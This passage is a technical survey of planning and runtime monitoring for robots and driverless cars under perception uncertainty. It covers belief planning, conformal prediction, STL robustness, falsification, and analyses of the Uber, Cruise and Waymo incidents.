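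Tumova and colleagues show how this behaviour can follow from the specification. Their planner maximises STL robustness, a measure of how far a trajectory is from violating the formula, and applies it to beliefs. Since robustness increases as uncertainty falls, the planned path goes through the light, even though the formula only asks the robot to visit two goals and avoid obstacles. In a second example, the formula refers to the uncertainty directly:

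(in_start U variance ≤ ε) ∧ G(variance ≥ ε → speed ≤ limit) ∧ F goal

The robot has to stay in the starting area until the variance of its position estimate falls to ε, move slowly whenever the estimate is poor, and eventually reach the goal. If the measurements in the starting area are too noisy for the variance to reach ε, no plan satisfies the formula.

Some faster planners ignore the value of information. On a one-dimensional version of the problem, *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) found that the best planners first went to the light and then to the goal. A method called QMDP did worse because it chooses each action as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next step, and so assigns no value to the detour to the light.

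### Uncertain labels

The robot in the light-dark domain is uncertain about its own position. In *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty*, Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2026) consider a robot that knows its position but not the labels of the regions around it, such as whether a site is on fire. The task is a formula in LTL over finite traces. Because the formula depends on the labels, the robot is also uncertain how much of the task it has completed, so its belief covers both the labels and its progress on the task.

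The engineer has to supply a prior probability for each label and the sensor's accuracy from each viewpoint. The planner then builds a tree of possible movements and observations, uses Bayes' rule to update the belief after each observation, and spends most of its time extending the plans that look best so far.

One of their examples is a rover that has to collect a good rock and can judge a nearby rock's quality with 80% accuracy. Suppose there are three rocks, each good with probability 0.5. Picking one without looking succeeds half the time. If the rover instead takes the first rock that its sensor reports as good, or the last one if it reports none, it succeeds with probability

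0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.725

Now suppose one rock is good with probability 0.95. A report of "bad" lowers that probability only to 0.83, and a report of "good" raises another rock's probability only to 0.80. No single look at any rock would change the rover's choice, so looking wastes time. Ho and colleagues observed the same pattern. When the rocks were uncertain, the plan included visits to all of them, depending on what the rover observed, but when one was very probably good, the rover went straight to it.

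The model assumes that a second look from the same place adds no information, which avoids the overconfidence of treating successive frames as independent. If two reports of "good" were independent, they would raise the probability that a rock is good from 0.5 to 0.94. In this model, the first report raises it to 0.80 and a second from the same place leaves it there. The model treats looks from different places as independent, which is too optimistic if fog affects all of them or the detector does not recognise the object from any side.

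If the model is correct, the success probability that the planner reports is exact for the plan it has found and never exceeds the best achievable value, so the user can stop the search at any time. But if the engineer sets a rock's prior to 0.95 and the true figure is 0.6, the planner reports 95%, the rover succeeds 60% of the time, and it never makes the observation that might have revealed the mistake.

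Ho and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of four tasks, with 60 seconds of planning per trial, and their method performed best overall. A planner designed for the worst case did well when some plan was certain to succeed, but it struggled on the other tasks.

The fire example shows why a reported probability should be compared with a baseline. A drone has to leave by exit A if there is a fire and by exit B if there is none. The prior probabilities of fire at the three sites are 0.35, 0.84 and 0.89, and the computed plan succeeds with probability 0.93. If the sites are independent and one fire anywhere is enough, there is a fire with probability 0.99, so flying straight to exit A would succeed more often than the plan. The formula presumably concerns only the sites that the drone visits, but the description is unclear on this point. The formula for the rock task is also misleading, because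 it contains F(sample → good), which is true at the first step, when the rover has not sampled anything. The intended requirement is F(sample ∧ good).

### Replanning when a label proves wrong

Planning for every possible observation in advance takes a lot of computing. Taheri and Aksaray (2025) avoid this in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*. Their robot moves on a grid in which each cell has a probability for every possible label. It computes a plan from the current probabilities and replaces the plan whenever it observes a label that differs from its estimate.

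The plan takes all these probabilities into account. According to Taheri and Aksaray, the earlier *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2022) instead used thresholds to turn probabilities into definite labels. With a threshold of 0.8, a label with a probability of 0.81 would count the same as one with 0.99.

In one test, a robot had to pick up an item and deliver it, written as F(pick_up ∧ F delivery), on 500 random maps of 36 cells.

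| Method | Maps solved | Average path on solved maps |
|---|---|---|
| one plan made in advance | 139 | 6 steps |
| the same method with replanning added | 500 | 10.67 steps |
| Taheri and Aksaray | 500 | 9.75 steps |

The plan made in advance often led the robot to a cell that lacked the expected label, and the robot then waited there forever. This plan's average path is short only because the average excludes the maps where this happened. Replanning solves the problem, but each new plan takes 0.17 seconds on a map of 100 cells and 28 seconds on one of 2,500.

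Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot will complete the task, assuming that the task always remains possible and that the robot correctly reads every label within its sensor range. They call the second assumption "not restrictive" because modern sensors are accurate. The assumption is reasonable for their experiment with a real drone, which read printed markers, but not for a detector that misses a third of pedestrians. The software sets the probability of a label to 0 or 1 after a reading, so a single error can remove the real goal from the map until the robot reads that cell again.

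The method excludes formulas with G. Its scoring is also unsuitable for safety rules because it gives a violation the same penalty as never finishing the task. That may be acceptable if the violation loses a parcel, but not if it injures someone.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Engineers often don't know a neural network's error distribution, but they can use conformal prediction without it. The method uses examples with known answers to turn the network's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For example, an engineer who accepts an error rate of 10% could use 99 labelled images to produce sets that contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%.

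1. Run the network on each image and compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. A high score means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, and the engineer rounds it up if it is not a whole number. Suppose this score is 0.70.
3. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

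If the network gives "tree" 0.55, "person" 0.35 and "free space" 0.10, the set is {tree, person}. A robot that has to stay 0.5 metres from trees and 4 metres from people then stays 4 metres away.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, in which case it is at most 0.70 and the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

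The same procedure works for measured quantities. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the absolute error as the score, so the result is an interval around the estimate.

### Conformal prediction for a whole mission

A 90% guarantee for one image is not enough for a robot that labels thousands of map cells during a mission. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, solve this by treating a whole environment as one calibration example. Its score is the largest error in any observed cell, at any time and along any path:

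s = max (1 − probability of the cell's true label)

The sets then have the chosen probability of containing the true labels of all observed cells throughout the mission. The robot assumes each cell has whichever label in its set requires the greatest distance. If this leaves no route to the goal, it explores until the sets are small enough for a route to exist.

The group calibrated the method on 50 simulated environments and tested it on 61 others. Each environment contained a car, a truck, nine trees and a person, who often stood near the trees. One comparison method built its sets from the map's probabilities without calibration, and another always used the most likely label.

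| Method | Target | All true labels in the sets | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| uncalibrated sets | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

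Most of the comparison methods' failures happened when a tree partly hid the person and the map labelled the person's cell "tree". The conformal set for such a cell also contained "person", so the robot kept its distance. At the 95% setting, this caution made the path 53% longer than it was when the robot planned with the most likely label. Missions succeeded more often than the sets were fully correct, because a wrong label far from the robot's path does no harm.

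With a 95% target, the sets were fully correct slightly less often than that. Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of environments and paths. The theory requires the worst error over all possible paths, but they approximated it using ten paths per environment.

The guarantee also assumes that objects do not move, that the robot knows its own position, and that its sensor covers all directions and returns a measurement for every object in range. If the sensor receives nothing from an object, the map treats that object's space as free, and calibration does not correct this. The method handles only tasks where the robot must reach a goal while keeping set distances, so it would need to be extended to handle the order in the cup task.

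Guaranteeing a high success rate requires many calibration runs. For a target of 99% with n runs, the rank is 0.99 × (n + 1), which exceeds n unless n is at least 99. The group also drove a real robot at settings of 90%, 95% and 99%, using the 50 simulated environments for calibration. Fifty environments are too few for a 99% guarantee unless every set contains every label.

### When deployment differs from calibration

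Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the method when this assumption fails. They varied the number and positions of the trees, which had the larger effect, and replaced midday light with dawn and dusk. At the 90% setting, the share of missions with fully correct sets fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and mission success fell from 96.7% to 93.4%.

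Driving and manipulation can break the assumption in several ways:

- The conditions change. A car calibrated in summer drives in snow, or a kitchen robot meets a transparent cup for the first time.
- The calibration images come from the same few drives, so they count as far fewer examples than there are frames.
- The robot's behaviour changes what it sees. A new grasping controller may hold the cup at an angle that hides its rim from the camera, even though the cup and camera are the same as before.

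The guarantee is also an average, even when the data are exchangeable. If one drive in ten is at night, coverage can be 90% overall but 95% by day and 45% at night. If 1% of the objects are pedestrians, the sets could omit "person" for all of them and still reach 90% coverage. Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating separately for each condition and important class, but each group then needs enough examples.

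If the shift is limited, a stricter threshold can compensate. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* describes how to enlarge the sets when an engineer can bound the difference between the calibration and deployment distributions. For example, the engineer might assume that the sets may always fail on a new kind of run, and that all other runs resemble the calibration data. If the engineer can justify a limit of 5% on the new runs, aiming for 94.7% coverage (0.90/0.95) on the others keeps coverage at 90% overall.

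### Choosing a method

| Method | What the engineer must know | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance constraints | mean and variance of Gaussian errors | a limit on the probability of violation at each step | wide margins |
| conditional value at risk | the error distribution, including rare large errors | a limit on the average severity of the worst cases | wider margins if large errors occur |
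| planning over beliefs | prior probabilities and sensor accuracy from each viewpoint | a success probability that is correct if the model is | a large search, and time spent looking |
| replanning | the possible labels; nearby readings must be correct | completion, if the task remains possible | longer paths and repeated planning |
| conformal sets | labelled runs that resemble deployment | a chosen success rate, averaged over runs | data collection and detours |

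Chance constraints suit distances and speeds from well-understood sensors. Conformal sets are usually better for labels such as "pedestrian", which have no mean or variance, if the engineer can collect about a hundred representative runs. Planning over beliefs is worth the effort when the robot can move to a better viewpoint and someone has measured the sensor's accuracy from each viewpoint. Replanning alone is enough if readings taken at close range are almost never wrong, as with printed markers. An engineer can also combine methods, for example by replacing the Gaussian margin zσ on a distance with a conformal interval.

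None of these methods makes very low failure rates easy to establish. For a limit of one in a million and σ = 0.3 metres, the Gaussian formula gives a margin of 1.43 metres, about twice the margin for 1%. Conformal prediction would need 999,999 calibration runs for the same limit. The Gaussian formula avoids this requirement only by assuming the shape of the distribution for errors so rare that the engineer has probably never observed one.

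## Checking behaviour against the specification in simulation and on the road

Randomly chosen test drives seldom reveal rare perception errors, so engineers search for them in simulators. Because a simulator places every object, it can record the true trace alongside the reported one. On a real road, a car usually has only the reported trace, so checks made there are weaker.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a scene in which the whole system violates its specification. The engineer chooses what may vary, such as speeds, positions and lighting. The software simulates one scene, scores the ground-truth trace against the specification, changes the scene and tries again.

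A score of "satisfied" or "violated" gives the search no direction, so most falsifiers use the robustness of signal temporal logic (STL). Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, write every predicate as f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state, and build up the robustness of a formula from its parts:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
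| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two values |
| G[a, b] φ | the lowest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| F[a, b] φ | the highest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a, b] ψ | for each time t′ between t + a and t + b, take the lower of ψ at t′ and the lowest value of φ from t to t′; then take the highest result |

A positive robustness value means the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means the trace violates it. For G(distance ≥ 5 m), a drive with a closest approach of 6.2 metres scores 1.2, and one with a closest approach of 5.1 metres scores 0.1. The falsifier tries variations of the second drive first.

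Images make the search much harder, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid searching most of them. Their first test concerns a car with automatic emergency braking that must never hit a stationary vehicle ahead. A radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and a neural network to warn of an obstacle. The search works as follows:

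1. Simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and record which starting speeds and distances avoid a collision.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only there can a misclassification decide whether the car crashes.
4. Generate pictures for those combinations and find some that the real network misclassifies. Three numbers describe each picture: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.
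5. Simulate the complete system with those pictures.

The network AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. When the car started 40 metres away at 25 mph, such a miss led to a crash with a robustness of −24.6. Robustness is the lowest distance in metres, so the simulated car presumably drove through the obstacle. At the same speed but from 45 metres, the car stopped with 7.7 metres to spare despite a miss. In a third scene, moving the other vehicle sideways, to where AlexNet recognised it, turned a crash into a stop with 9.1 metres to spare.

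A second network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a vehicle 4.88 metres away. The error did not affect braking, because the braking system uses the radar at that distance.

### Failures that average accuracy hides

In their second test, Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of 200 validation images correctly. The group then varied the cow's position, its orientation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of similar images that the network misclassified. In most of the simulations with misclassified images, the car hit the cow.

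The 95% figure does not show how the errors are distributed. A network that fails on one particular pose will miss a cow in that pose in frame after frame, so the car may never brake.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to the harmless miss at 4.88 metres and the fatal one at 40 metres. Falsification distinguishes them because it scores the behaviour of the whole car.

A counterexample proves that the simulated system can fail, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the system meets its specification, because the search covers only the dimensions the engineer chose. A search over position, orientation and colour, for example, cannot find a failure caused by fog. The share of failures in a search is also not an estimate of the failure rate on the road, because the search is designed to find failures.

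### Ordinary roadside objects

In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied falsification to the driving software Apollo 7.0. They varied only common roadside objects, such as bins, benches and trees, and followed published guidelines for placing them. Apollo violated 15 of 24 Chinese traffic laws that the simulator could test.

In most cases Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed, for example because it mistook a bin for a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. In one scenario it misclassified a red light as green.

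The group also split the laws into 82 smaller formulas, so that the search would not stop at the easiest violation. For example, G(a ∧ b) becomes G a and G b, and violating either one violates the original. A search of up to 620 simulated runs found violations of 19.75 formulas on average with seven objects and 13.25 with one. Apollo violated seven formulas even with no added objects, so the objects account for about 13 of the roughly 20 violations.

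These counts show that an error can start inside the perception software, since the camera images and lidar points that reached Apollo looked normal. Some of the misclassifications lasted for many frames. The counts come from a search for bad cases in a simulator, so they do not measure how often a car on the road would misclassify a bin.

Sun and colleagues built their traces from messages that Apollo subscribes to. Anyone repeating such a test has to take the traffic light's colour in the trace from the simulator. If the colour comes from Apollo's perception, and Apollo mistakes a red light for green, a car that runs the light will still satisfy the rule.

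### Three verdicts on the road

A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and judges it against the specification. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give it three possible verdicts:

- **Violated:** no continuation of the trace so far can satisfy the formula.
- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

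For the formula "wait U clear" at a pedestrian crossing, the monitor's verdict is "undecided" while the car waits and the crossing is occupied. It becomes "satisfied" at the first step when the crossing is clear, or "violated" if the car stops waiting before then. The "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are final, and the monitor reaches them as soon as the trace determines them.

The monitor is a finite-state machine that software generates from the formula. Its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but Bauer and colleagues found that almost all the monitors for a standard collection of specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions, which is small enough to run in a car.

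Many formulas can reach only one of the final verdicts, and some can reach neither:

| Formula | Can become "satisfied" | Can become "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| wait U clear | yes | yes |
| F in_sink | yes | no |
| G(red → ¬enter) | no | yes |
| G F charger | no | no |
| G(request → F response) | no | no |

The formula G F charger says that a robot returns to its charger infinitely often. No finite trace can decide it, because the robot might keep returning afterwards or never go there again. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that 43 of the 97 formulas in the standard collection also stay undecided after any finite trace. For a safety rule such as G(red → ¬enter), the best verdict a car can get is "undecided", which means that no violation has appeared yet.

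Adding a deadline to a liveness property removes the problem. If a deadline is not acceptable, the monitor can give a more detailed verdict. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, split "undecided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the formula would be true or false if the trace ended now. For G(request → F response), the verdict is "possibly false" while a request is unanswered and "possibly true" otherwise.

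Fischer's monitor instead predicts the final outcome. It assumes that the system is a finite-state Markov chain in which every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. The monitor builds a chain from only the states and transitions seen so far. In that chain, the formula comes true with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor reports the corresponding verdict. It then compares how well the trace fits this chain with how well it fits the best alternative under which the verdict would be wrong.

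For example, suppose a robot keeps circling through a loop that includes its charger, and every possible move has a probability of at least 1%. After the robot has left each place in the loop 300 times, the record is about 20 times less likely if the loop has an unseen exit than if it has none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The confidence grows without limit as the trace gets longer. However, Fischer assumes that the monitor observes every state correctly, and false detections of the charger would undermine the verdict.

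A monitor may also be undecided because it cannot observe the current state well enough. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for this case. One means that the outcome is unknown but the monitor will never detect a violation.

### The margin rule

When the predicates are measured quantities, robustness can show that a verdict on the reported trace also holds for the true one. If every predicate value in the reported trace is within d of its true value at all times, the robustness of any formula is also within d of its true value. The two traces therefore get the same verdict whenever the reported robustness is more than d away from zero.

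The proof goes through the formula piece by piece. For a single predicate, the claim is the assumption itself. Negation only changes the sign, so it leaves the size of the error alone. For "and", let a and b be the true values and a′ and b′ the reported ones. Then

min(a, b) ≥ min(a′ − d, b′ − d) = min(a′, b′) − d

and the same argument gives the upper limit. It also works for "or" and for the temporal operators, which only take lowest and highest values over time. Therefore

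true robustness ≥ reported robustness − d

If the reported robustness is greater than d, the true robustness is positive and the true trace satisfies the formula. If it is less than −d, the true trace violates the formula. If it is between −d and d, the true trace may satisfy or violate the formula. Donzé and Maler state this as a theorem in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, following an earlier proof by Fainekos and Pappas (2009).

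Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle in front throughout a drive, and its range sensor is off by at most d = 0.5 metres. The formula is G(distance − 5 ≥ 0).

| Lowest reading | Reported robustness | True lowest distance | Verdict on the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 m | 1.2 | 5.7 to 6.7 m | satisfied |
| 5.3 m | 0.3 | 4.8 to 5.8 m | undecided |
| 4.4 m | −0.6 | 3.9 to 4.9 m | violated |

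The error d applies to the value of the predicate, which may combine readings from several sensors. If the rule requires a two-second gap, the predicate is distance − 2 × speed ≥ 0. A speed error of up to 0.2 m/s then raises d from 0.5 metres to 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9 metres.

The car can also come closer between two samples than at either of them. Fainekos and Pappas deal with this by assuming a limit on how fast the signal can change. If the gap changes by at most 5 m/s and the sensor takes ten readings a second, the gap can dip at most 0.25 metres below the lower of two neighbouring samples. The reported robustness then has to exceed 0.75.

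Timing errors need a separate margin. If a car must stop within 5 seconds of a request and is recorded as stopping after 4.8, a clock error of 0.3 seconds could hide a violation, even if the speed sensor is accurate. Donzé and Maler define time robustness as how far events can shift before the formula changes its truth value, which is 0.2 seconds in this example.

The margin rule does not help with an object the car never detected. Suppose a cyclist is 4 metres ahead and the detector misses them, so the software reports the distance to the next vehicle, 40 metres. The error is 36 metres, not 0.5. The sensor still meets its specification, which describes only how accurately the sensor measures objects it has found.

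If the detector finds nothing, the result can be even more misleading. The minimum distance over an empty list is infinite by convention, so the monitor assigns its highest robustness to a scene in which the detector may have missed everything. Misread colours and classes cause a similar problem, since reporting "red" as "green" is a categorical error rather than a small numerical one.

### Faults shared by the monitor and the controller

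A monitor that uses the same perception output as the controller has the same perception errors. It would not have raised an alarm in the earlier example, when the car entered the intersection because the red light was misread.

If a model checker has proved that the controller satisfies the formula on every reported trace, a monitor checking the same formula on the same trace can raise an alarm only if the car or its surroundings do not behave as modelled. It can therefore catch programming errors, failing brakes and false assumptions about the surroundings, but not perception errors. Detecting those requires a source of information that does not have the same errors.

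Any such source also adds false alarms. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, a car will have about one every three hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day, will have about 2,900 a day. If each false alarm triggers hard braking, the monitor may cause more accidents than it prevents.

### Separate sensors and consistency checks

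In Dreossi and colleagues' first test, a separate sensor, the radar, made the camera's mistakes harmless below 30 metres but had no effect above that.

A second sensor's effect on the false alarm rate depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' reports. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and each report an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other.

| Alarm when | Obstacles missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
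|---|---|---|
| the camera reports an obstacle | 5% | 1% |
| either sensor does | 0.25% | 2% |
| both sensors do | 9.75% | 0.01% |

The 0.25% figure assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinds both sensors in 2% of scenes, the share of missed obstacles rises to about 2.2%. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which specially shaped objects deceived camera and lidar detectors together.

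The second sensor also needs its own software. In the roadside-object tests, Apollo drew wrong conclusions from normal sensor data, so an extra camera feeding the same program might not have changed the result. Neither radar nor a second following-distance sensor can help identify the colour of a traffic light. The car would need a second camera with a separately developed classifier, or a traffic light that broadcasts its colour by radio.

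A consistency check compares the sensors and raises an alarm when they disagree. For example:

G(radar_object → F[0, 0.3 s] camera_object)

The camera has 0.3 seconds to confirm what the radar has found. A longer limit would reduce false alarms from brief dropouts, but a car at 15 m/s already travels 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. The check does not show which sensor is right, so a car that brakes whenever the two disagree also brakes for radar echoes from a metal plate in the road.

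Checks within one sensor's output, such as the Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) rule about vanishing objects, need no extra hardware. They can detect when a pedestrian disappears from the output in mid-road, but not when the detector never found the pedestrian at all. Comparing two sensors also fails to reveal a pedestrian whom both miss.

### Monitors that estimate the true state

A monitor can also treat the true state as hidden and estimate it. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a network to predict robustness values from images. They use conformal prediction to turn each prediction into a lower bound on the true robustness that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The formulas refer only to the past, as in "the distance has been safe for the last five seconds",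 so the monitor does not need to predict the future.

Like the margin rule, the method relies on the fact that taking the lowest or highest of several values cannot increase the error. A single calibration therefore covers every way of combining the basic statements using "and" and "or", and an operator can change the rule without retraining the network.

One version of the monitor predicts the current predicate values in each frame and stores them. To judge the last five seconds at ten frames a second, it combines 51 predictions and must allow for the worst error among them. The other version directly predicts the robustness of the whole statement about the last five seconds. On a benchmark with a pedestrian at a crossroads, the first version gave tighter bounds over short periods, while the second version's bounds were up to four times tighter over long ones. Both reached the guaranteed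 coverage on recorded driving data from Waymo.

Tighter bounds mean fewer false alarms. If a car must keep 5 metres away, a monitor that subtracts 2 metres from every predicted distance raises an alarm when the prediction falls below 7 metres, while one that subtracts 0.5 metres raises it below 5.5. In slow traffic with gaps of 6 metres, the first monitor would raise alarms constantly and the second would raise none.

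This calibration compares the predictions with the true state, so unlike a range sensor's error limit, it includes objects that the network missed completely. If such misses affect more than 5% of the calibration runs, a 95% bound must be very loose to cover them. If they are rarer, they can fall within the 5% of cases where the bound may fail.

The stronger form of the guarantee covers every moment of a run at once, while the weaker form covers a single randomly chosen moment, so failures could be concentrated in the few seconds when a pedestrian is close. The monitor of Kapoor and colleagues, which compares image embeddings, agreed closely with the true labels in several manipulation environments, but Hoxha and colleagues point out that it offers no certified coverage.

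Other monitors use a hidden Markov model, in which the true state changes at random and each state produces noisy sensor readings with known probabilities. The monitor updates the probability of each state after every reading and raises an alarm when danger is likely enough. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning such monitors with probabilistic verification of the learned monitors.

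Such a monitor could have caught the car that entered on red. Suppose a red light turns green with probability 1% per frame and then stays green for the period in question, and the detector reports the wrong colour in 5% of frames. If the monitor starts out certain that the light is red, the first "green" report raises the probability of green to only

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

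The light is still red with probability 84%, so the monitor can stop the car from entering. Further "green" reports raise the probability of green to 79%, 98.7% and 99.9%. A monitor that requires 99% therefore raises an alarm on each of the first three frames of every real green light. If the controller sets off at the first "green" report, all three alarms are false.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. In one type of failure that Sun and colleagues observed, Apollo's detector kept reporting green whatever the light's actual colour. After four such frames at a red light, this monitor would assign a 99.9% probability to green. The engineer can add a hidden state for a stuck detector, but then even a long series of "green" reports leaves some doubt, and the monitor will sometimes hold the car back at a green light.

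## Finding the cause when a driverless car breaks a rule

After a crash or a traffic ticket, an engineer has to find out which part of the system to repair. The specification may have lacked the rule, or the detector may have missed the pedestrian, and fixing one of these faults won't fix the other. The engineer can narrow the search by evaluating a formula on both the true trace and the reported trace of the same drive.

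### Four questions

The engineer first writes the broken rule as a formula, even if the developer never did, and then asks four questions in order.

| Question | Evidence | Repair if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the specification contain the rule? | the requirements and software version in use that day | add or correct the rule |
| Did every proposition have a definition that covers this situation? | the list of object classes and signals; a log field that is absent or never changes | define the proposition, or keep the car out of such situations |
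| Did the reported values match the true ones? | raw camera and lidar recordings, compared with the detections, tracks and predictions at each step | improve perception, or change the rule so that the error does less harm |
| Did the controller obey the rule, given the reported values? | the planner's chosen action, the rules it ranked, and the commands to the brakes and steering | correct the controller or the ranking |

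Comparing the true trace with the reported trace helps to find the cause. If the true trace violates the formula and the reported trace satisfies it, a proposition had the wrong value. If both violate it, either the controller's commands broke the rule or the brakes and steering did not carry them out. If the car broke the law but both traces satisfy every formula, the rule is missing from the specification or stated incorrectly there.

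Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show the difference between a wrong value and a wrong response. The 2024 recall involved a wrong value, because the software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road but might slow down without stopping. These cars responded wrongly to a correct value, so the reported trace would violate a rule such as G(flooded → F[0, 5 s] stationary).

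The engineer should work through all four questions, because more than one answer can be no. The engineer can then replay the recorded drive in a simulator, correcting one fault at a time, to see which corrections would have prevented the violation.

There is no public evidence that the companies in the following cases use LTL. The formulas are reconstructions of the rules. Outsiders have to rely on investigators' reports and the companies' filings to answer the questions.

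### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the software's output.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
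| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

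The relevant rule is the general duty to avoid hitting people. One version is G(person_in_path → F[0, 0.5 s] braking), where "person_in_path" means that a person is in the car's path or about to enter it.

Uber's software could not classify Herzberg correctly because its definition of a pedestrian covered only people near a crosswalk.

The reported values were also wrong. Whenever the classification changed, the tracker discarded the object's earlier positions. Estimating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after each change the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object in the next lane, which would never enter the car's path. When a classification lasted long enough for an estimate, the software predicted that she would move along the next lane, as a vehicle would. The sensors first detected her early enough for the car to stop. It was about 110 metres away at 44 mph, and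 braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about 48 metres.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had placed her in the car's path, but the controller then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because of false alarms, to give the software time to verify a hazard or the operator time to take over. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² without this pause, it would have reached the point of impact at less than 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

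Hekmatnejad and colleagues require that an object keep its class until it disappears. This record violates that requirement repeatedly, so an engineer could have found the tracking fault without knowing what the object was.

After the crash, Uber changed the tracker to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB, Uber ran the crash data through its new software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The test shows that the new software handles this scene, but not how much each change contributed, because Uber made several at once.

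The software was only part of the NTSB's explanation. The board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

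A suitable rule for the moments after such a crash is

G((person_struck ∧ stationary) → (stationary W all_clear))

where "person_struck" stays true after the impact and "all_clear" means that someone has checked around and under the car. In its November 2023 recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise wrote that the software had wrongly characterised the collision as a lateral one. It therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was. The controller did what Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact, so the fault was in the reported type of collision.

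An engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car's raw data therefore contradicted its report, and an investigator who looked only at the list of tracked objects would have missed the contradiction.

An engineer can also make this error less dangerous by having the car stay still after every collision until it has positive evidence that nobody is under or beside it. If the car then misclassifies a collision, it only blocks a lane while a remote operator checks the cameras.

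### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. As a formula, the rule is

G(bus_signal → ¬passing_bus)

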